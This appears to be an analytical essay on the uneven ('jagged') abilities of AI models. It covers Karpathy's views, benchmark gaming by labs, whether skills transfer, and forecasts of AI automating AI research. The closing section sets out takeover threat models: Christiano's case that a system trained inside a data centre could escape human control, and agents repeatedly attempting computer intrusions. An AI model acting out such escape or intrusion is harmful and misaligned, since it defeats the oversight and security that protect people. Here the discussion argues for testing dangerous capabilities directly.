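Karpathy's review includes a drawing of human and AI ability as two spiky shapes, which he likes because it shows that "human intelligence is also jagged in its own different way". Human answers to the car-wash question support this. When the survey company Rapidata put it to 10,000 people for Wunderlich, 71.5% correctly said to drive, about the same as GPT-5, which was right seven times out of ten. People tapping an answer on a screen may not have thought about it for long, but the models may not have either.

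*A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, objects to the comparison. It argues that people also forget to carry the one when they add, but nobody wants a machine that does, and a system that runs important infrastructure should be more reliable than we are. That is a fair standard for deciding what to trust a model with, but as an account of intelligence it more or less concedes that people have gaps too. In practice, the difference is that we have had a lifetime to learn where other people's gaps are. We know that a good accountant will also remember to bring the car to the car wash, and we can't yet make inferences like that about an LLM.

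### Does practice carry over?

If RLVR improved only the tasks that labs train on, the gaps would close only as fast as labs could build training environments. That limit matters much less if practice at maths also makes a model better at giving advice. The evidence on whether skills transfer this way is mixed. It is also hard to collect, because people have to judge the results on tasks that no program can check.

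When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it asked people whether they preferred responses from o1-preview or GPT-4o. They preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for maths, coding and data analysis, but not for personal writing. This fits Karpathy's account well, though it concerns only the first such model.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models trained for reasoning and found that most of those that got better at maths improved little at other tasks. They then trained one model on maths alone in two ways. Reinforcement learning produced gains that carried over to other kinds of task, while imitating worked solutions often reduced the model's general ability. Bhatia's puzzle model also learned by imitation, so an RLVR-trained model might have done better on the easy boards.

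At Sequoia, Karpathy said that agents' code works but is often bloated, repetitive and brittle, and that he could not get a model to keep simplifying microGPT, his tiny program for training an LLM. Tests reward code that runs, but he suspects that training has no good reward for elegance, though he sees no fundamental obstacle to adding one. He also thinks that almost anything can be made checkable to some degree, and suggests a panel of LLM judges for writing. But he once saw an LLM judge give full marks to gibberish, which is a reason to be careful with that idea.

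Models have recently done surprisingly well at some tasks that look unfamiliar. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, and it scores players by comparing the number of actions they need with a human baseline. ARC Prize reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that Astra, when its earlier reasoning was kept available, needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96.0% of levels. The organisers had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. In *DrivingBench*, Ramabadran, Mahns and Gessler let models steer a real Toyota around a course of cones. Astra got 49% of the way on its first attempt and finished on its second, while Claude Fable 5.1 got no further than 45% in three attempts.

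*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* argues that if all a model's other training doesn't help it with a simple sliding puzzle, it probably can't reason about anything really new. The ARC-AGI-3 result makes that hard to defend as a general claim. But a program can score both the games and the driving course, so neither is evidence about tasks a program can't score. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much similar material Astra trained on, either. Models also still have odd gaps. August (2026), a screenwriter, spent a few hours over several days in July giving frontier models jigsaw puzzles and found them terrible at solving them.

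### Why do benchmark scores rise together?

Models' scores on different benchmarks are closely related, which seems at first to count against jaggedness. If every ability depended on a separate decision by a lab, a model's maths score would be a poor guide to its other scores. *Observational Scaling Laws* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation between models on a set of standard benchmarks, and the largest factor looked like general ability. Most of those models predate RLVR, but *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (Greg Burnham, Epoch AI, 2025) found a strong general factor in newer models as well. The second factor in that analysis reflected a profile typical of Claude models, which were good at agent tasks and weaker at vision and maths.

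Correlated scores and jaggedness conflict less than they seem to, because correlation compares different models, while jaggedness describes the differences between one model's own scores. Suppose one model scores 60 on maths and 20 on common sense, and its successor scores 90 and 30. Both scores have risen, but the gap between them has grown from 40 points to 60.

The common factor counts against the strongest version of "labs care", in which nothing improves unless somebody trains it. But Burnham points out that scores could rise together either because skills carry over or because developers work on all the benchmarks at once. The benchmarks also mostly cover things labs want to improve. Nobody has a representative sample of the tasks people might want done, so no single score can meaningfully measure how jagged a model is. Existing measures, such as the set of simple reasoning problems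 in Salesforce's *Jagged Intelligence*, test for weaknesses where researchers already suspect them.

### Why Karpathy stopped trusting benchmarks

A benchmark meets all three of Karpathy's conditions for practice because a lab can repeat the questions, ask thousands of them efficiently and score the answers automatically. Training on the actual test questions would be cheating, but a lab can write or generate many similar ones and train on those instead. The score then rises faster than the ability the benchmark was meant to measure. Karpathy calls this "benchmaxxing" and says that "training on the test set is a new art form", though he doesn't name any lab that does it.

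The best-known case of benchmark gaming that year involved Meta. In April 2025 it announced that its Llama 4 Maverick had scored 1417 on LM Arena, where people choose between two anonymous answers, and ranked second. But Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation, as its announcement acknowledged, and released a different one, which came 32nd when it was added to the rankings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site before the launch. Choosing the best of 27 raises the score even without extra training. If all the variants were equally good, the highest score would on average be above the true level by about twice the standard error (the typical size of the random error).

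LM Arena ranks models by people's votes, so this case is a better example of the incentive to win upvotes than of RLVR. Training on questions that resemble a benchmark's is harder to detect, because it happens inside the lab and really does make the model better at that kind of question.

Testers have several partial defences in 2026. Li and colleagues fixed their questions and recorded a digital fingerprint of them before testing any model, which prevents testers from quietly changing the questions to suit a result. They also committed to their analysis in advance. Their paired questions detect a model that has only learned to say "drive". For example, an added instruction raised GPT-5.4's score by 9 points on an ordinary test but did not improve its selectivity. ARC Prize tests whether a model can work out an unfamiliar game, and DrivingBench uses a physical car, which is slow and expensive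 to practise with. But researchers usually publish their questions so that others can check the work, and any lab can then train on them.

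## What does uneven ability imply for the pace of AI progress?

In October 2025, Karpathy thought that AI agents able to do an employee's work were about ten years away, a cautious view in his industry. Fortune (2025) contrasts it with the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expected AI to be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027.

Karpathy gave the estimate in Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, the interview in which he also called reinforcement learning terrible. He compared agents with an intern or employee you might hire. He said you wouldn't give that person's work to Claude or Codex yet, because they weren't intelligent enough, handled images and other media poorly, and couldn't operate a computer properly. They also lacked continual learning, so you couldn't tell them something once and expect them to remember it.

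Karpathy said his ten-year estimate was a feeling, based on about 15 years of watching people make predictions about AI. The problems looked solvable but hard, and "it just feels like a decade to me". He had also worked on a failed project at OpenAI, long before LLMs worked well, to build an agent that operated web pages with a mouse and keyboard. It failed because an agent that clicks at random almost never earns a reward to learn from. He thinks the field has tried several times to build the whole agent before it had the parts it needed.

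Two months later, his review predicted "rapid and continued progress" and also said that a lot of work remained. Both can be true if models still lack many abilities. A model can improve quickly at everything a lab trains it on and still forget what a colleague told it last week, and most jobs need both skill and memory. Karpathy also wrote of a "slow enough takeoff", meaning that AI wouldn't surpass human ability so quickly that working alongside it would be pointless. He guessed that the industry had realised less than a tenth of the models' existing potential, which would leave years of work even if the models stopped improving. He told Patel that he expected AGI to blend into the roughly 2% annual economic growth of the past two and a half centuries.

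Whether jaggedness itself slows progress is a separate question. People have drawn nearly opposite conclusions from it, and Patel has drawn both.

### Why high scores might mislead

Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, was cautious about the pace of progress. Labs were paying a supply chain of companies to build training environments that taught models to use a web browser or make financial models in Excel, and he took this as a bad sign, since people don't need to rehearse every program they might use at work. He argued that if models were about to learn on the job as people do, this preparation would be pointless, and if they weren't, AGI was not close. By AGI he meant AI that could completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs, which he expected in a decade or two.

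Patel tells a story about a dinner with a biologist and an AI researcher. The biologist's work included looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell, or only looked like one. The researcher replied that image classification was a textbook problem and that it would be easy to train a model for it. Patel thought the reply missed the point, because nobody is going to build a training pipeline for the way one lab prepares its slides, and then another for the next small task. A job contains hundreds of these tasks, and they change from day to day.

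On this view, a high score in maths or coding shows what a model can do after enormous amounts of practice, but most jobs consist largely of things it hasn't practised. Patel's main evidence was the AI labs' revenue. He argued that companies would spend trillions of dollars a year on AI that could replace knowledge workers, and that the labs' revenue was about 10,000 times too small for that.

The argument about training environments is weaker than it looks. Patel concedes that teaching a common tool once, during training, can be more efficient than having every copy of the model learn it separately. A lab might therefore build these environments even if it expected its models to learn on the job.

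By June 2026, models were improving more slowly at operating ordinary computer programs than at coding, even though it is easy to check whether an agent ordered the right thing from a shop. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* attributes this partly to a lack of what Patel calls "grindability". A lab can easily set a thousand agents the same coding task, but Amazon would block them if they all went through the same checkout. Karpathy's conditions for practice already cover this problem, but computer use is a useful example because it offers a checkable reward without easy repetition.

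Karpathy said at Sequoia that almost anything can be made checkable to some degree. The software vendor MindStudio takes this to mean that tasks without a good automatic check today could still be automated later. Checkability would then affect the order in which AI takes over tasks more than which tasks it can ever do. That is reasonable for writing or design, where the result is hard to judge. But better checks don't help with winning an election, where the result is clear but nobody can rerun the campaign. Labs can build copies of shopping sites to train models on, and good coding agents may soon build them cheaply. For politics or starting a company, models will need to learn from very few examples or carry over skills from other training.

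### Why one spike might be enough

In November 2026 Patel announced that he had changed his mind. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. He still thinks models are worse than people at almost everything, but he argues that if they become very good at AI research, they can find the methods that fix their other weaknesses.

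For this to work, AI research has to be the kind of task models can practise, and much of it is. A researcher with an idea for a better training method can train a small model with it and see whether the model learns faster. Patel thinks this makes the field even better suited to AI than mathematics is. Mathematicians care about a conjecture mostly for the understanding that comes from settling it, whereas an AI lab can use a recipe that works even if nobody knows why. Trying thousands of ideas without much theory is therefore worth more to a lab than to a mathematics department. Patel also relays an argument by the AI researcher Sholto Douglas that someone could have invented the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, two years earlier. A tireless system good at connecting existing ideas might have found it then.

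Some of the acceleration has already happened. According to Patel, the evaluation organisation METR spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-scoped tasks at twice the rate of a year earlier. METR thought AI was probably responsible for most of the increase. The finding is limited to well-scoped tasks, however, and deciding what the task should be is often the hard part of research.

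In a related objection on X, Cindy Wu argued that before an AI can improve a measure of progress, somebody has to define one that it can't game. Patel (2026) answers in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open maths problems it solves. He adds that real improvements tend to show up everywhere. For example, researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it turned out to be good at producing images too.

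OpenAI's models give a reason to be careful with the text-prediction measure, the easiest of these to use. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same pretraining loss, yet o3 is far more capable. An automated researcher rewarded only for lowering that loss would not have been rewarded for inventing the training that produced o3. A lab could combine several measures, as Patel suggests, but then people would again be deciding what counts as progress.

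Even with perfect measures, the gains might run out. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better AI can keep getting much more out of a fixed supply of chips and real-world data. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives a 10–20% chance that this kind of feedback loop takes off within three years, and his median date for full automation is 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the chance of a takeoff in that period above 50%. Both think the gap between their estimates matters less than it sounds, because even Erdil's is high enough that the world should have a plan.

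Lambert (2026) makes a different objection in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*. He agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run training on many chips, which will make experiments much easier, but he doesn't think this will make the models "dramatically different in nature". He says researchers may be mistaking a speed-up in their coding for a speed-up in research as a whole.

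### What happened in 2026

Coding agents improved faster than Karpathy had suggested they would in his October interview. He told the Sequoia audience that he noticed the change during a break in December 2025, the month he published the review. The agents' code was coming out fine, he kept asking for larger pieces, and he couldn't remember when he had last corrected any of it. He called this a "stark transition" and said anyone who still thought of AI as something like ChatGPT needed to look again.

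Karpathy said in October that agents "just don't work", but within months he was trusting them with most of his programming. This change doesn't amount to a new forecast for AGI, because both optimists and pessimists would expect the fastest progress in coding, where agents get the most practice and the clearest feedback.

He then tried the same approach on AI research. His autoresearch project, released in March 2026, gives a coding agent the program that trains a small LLM. The agent repeatedly edits the program, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the model predicts unseen text better. In about two days, an agent working this way tried roughly 700 changes to nanochat, Karpathy's small ChatGPT-style model, and found about 20 that helped. Together they cut the time to train a model to the level of GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or by 11%. Karpathy had already tuned the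 program by hand, so the agent gave real research help, very close to what Patel describes.

The result also fits Erdil's doubts. Only about 3% of the changes were useful, which is fine when an experiment takes minutes on a small model but would be impractical if each one took a month on thousands of chips. The helpful changes carried over from a smaller model to a larger one, but both were tiny by commercial standards. Autoresearch shows that agents can tune an existing design, but it provides little evidence about whether they can invent an architecture as important as the transformer.

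The year's most striking results were in mathematics. An OpenAI model disproved a conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Another took 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations for fluid flow. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, considered among the most important in mathematics. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) also mentions AI proofs of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Patel recalls that in 2024 models could hardly solve high-school contest problems.

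The philosopher Toby Ord, whom Patel quotes, accepts that AI is starting to automate proof but sees very little evidence that it can "ask powerful questions" or open up new fields. Ord describes the gap fairly, but it is less reassuring than it was because, as Patel replies, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities. If persistence and wide knowledge alone can produce a field's most valuable results, a model may not need to be good at choosing questions to transform that field.

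Aaronson writes in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026) that twenty years ago even his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have agreed that the time to panic was when AI solved such problems. He criticises people who now say this was always to be expected and name some other feat that would impress them. Patel defended a milder version of moving the goalposts in 2025, arguing that if a model passes a test you thought required general intelligence and still can't do most jobs, it is reasonable to conclude that you were wrong about the test. Both views can be right. The proofs should make anyone less confident that the models' best abilities will level off soon, but they are little evidence of how the worst ones will develop.

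Tests on ordinary professional work fit Patel's 2025 view much better. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. In the research tasks, models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models analysed a data centre about as well as a contractor would.

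This is some evidence against the view that AI research will be next, since Epoch studies AI. But its staff mostly measure and explain AI rather than build it. No program can score whether a report found the most important point, whereas a lab looking for a faster training method can measure its progress. The employees' standard is also demanding, so a model could fall short on every task and still save people a lot of time.

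Software shows a similar gap between activity and results. Economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026). Some of the extra code may have gone into improving existing programs, which a count of releases would miss, but this seems unlikely to explain most of the difference.

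John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, gives the likeliest reason in *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026). A model can write far more code than a person without making that person 100 times as productive, because its weaker abilities, such as judgement and checking its own work, hold everything up. The arithmetic is unforgiving. If writing code is half of a job and AI makes it 100 times faster, the whole job goes only about twice as fast:

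speed-up = 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 ÷ 100) ≈ 1.98

The same formula shows how the delay could end suddenly. If AI also becomes 100 times faster at the other half, the overall speed-up rises from about 2 times to 100 times. As long as some part of AI research needs people, jaggedness will hold back the feedback loop that Patel expects. Once no part does, several years of slow results would be a poor guide to the pace of later progress.

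### Dangerous before reliable

Jaggedness could also lead people to underestimate a model's dangers. Someone who has just read a model's advice to walk to the car wash will find it hard to believe that the same model could be a threat. But a model can lack that kind of common sense and still be dangerous, and some dangerous tasks are easy to practise. When an agent tries to break into a computer, it is clear at once whether it has succeeded, and a lab can reset a copy of the computer and let the agent try again.

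Paul Christiano, who helped invent RLHF and recently joined OpenAI's board, applies this kind of reasoning to much more powerful systems. In Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he argues that a system trained entirely inside a data centre could be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it, even without years of practice in the outside world. He puts the chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three, unless AI development slows down.

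One reply is that weak spots also protect us. Schulman's bottlenecks apply to harmful projects too, and one weak step can ruin a long plan. If an agent gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time and can't correct mistakes, the whole plan succeeds only about 37% of the time. Beren Millidge, who took part in the same discussion as Schulman, describes a future in which AI excels at anything people can put into a benchmark, but a persistent gap between training and the real world limits its effect. He considers that future unlikely because he already sees skills carry over from reinforcement learning.

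A model's unreliability protects most against harmful plans that a single mistake would ruin or expose, and much less when an agent can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. An attack that works 1% of the time has about a 95% chance of working at least once in 300 independent attempts. Defenders may notice the failures, but an average success rate of 1% would make the model look harmless.

For the same reason, a single overall score is a poor warning of dangerous abilities. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 roughly tie on Epoch's index of general capability, yet Astra scored 65% on Epoch's own office work, 17 points below Fable. Models with similar overall scores can also differ in their ability to break into computers or help make a weapon. Labs and governments need to test those abilities directly, giving models many attempts and the best tools an attacker might have, even if the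 models still make silly mistakes.
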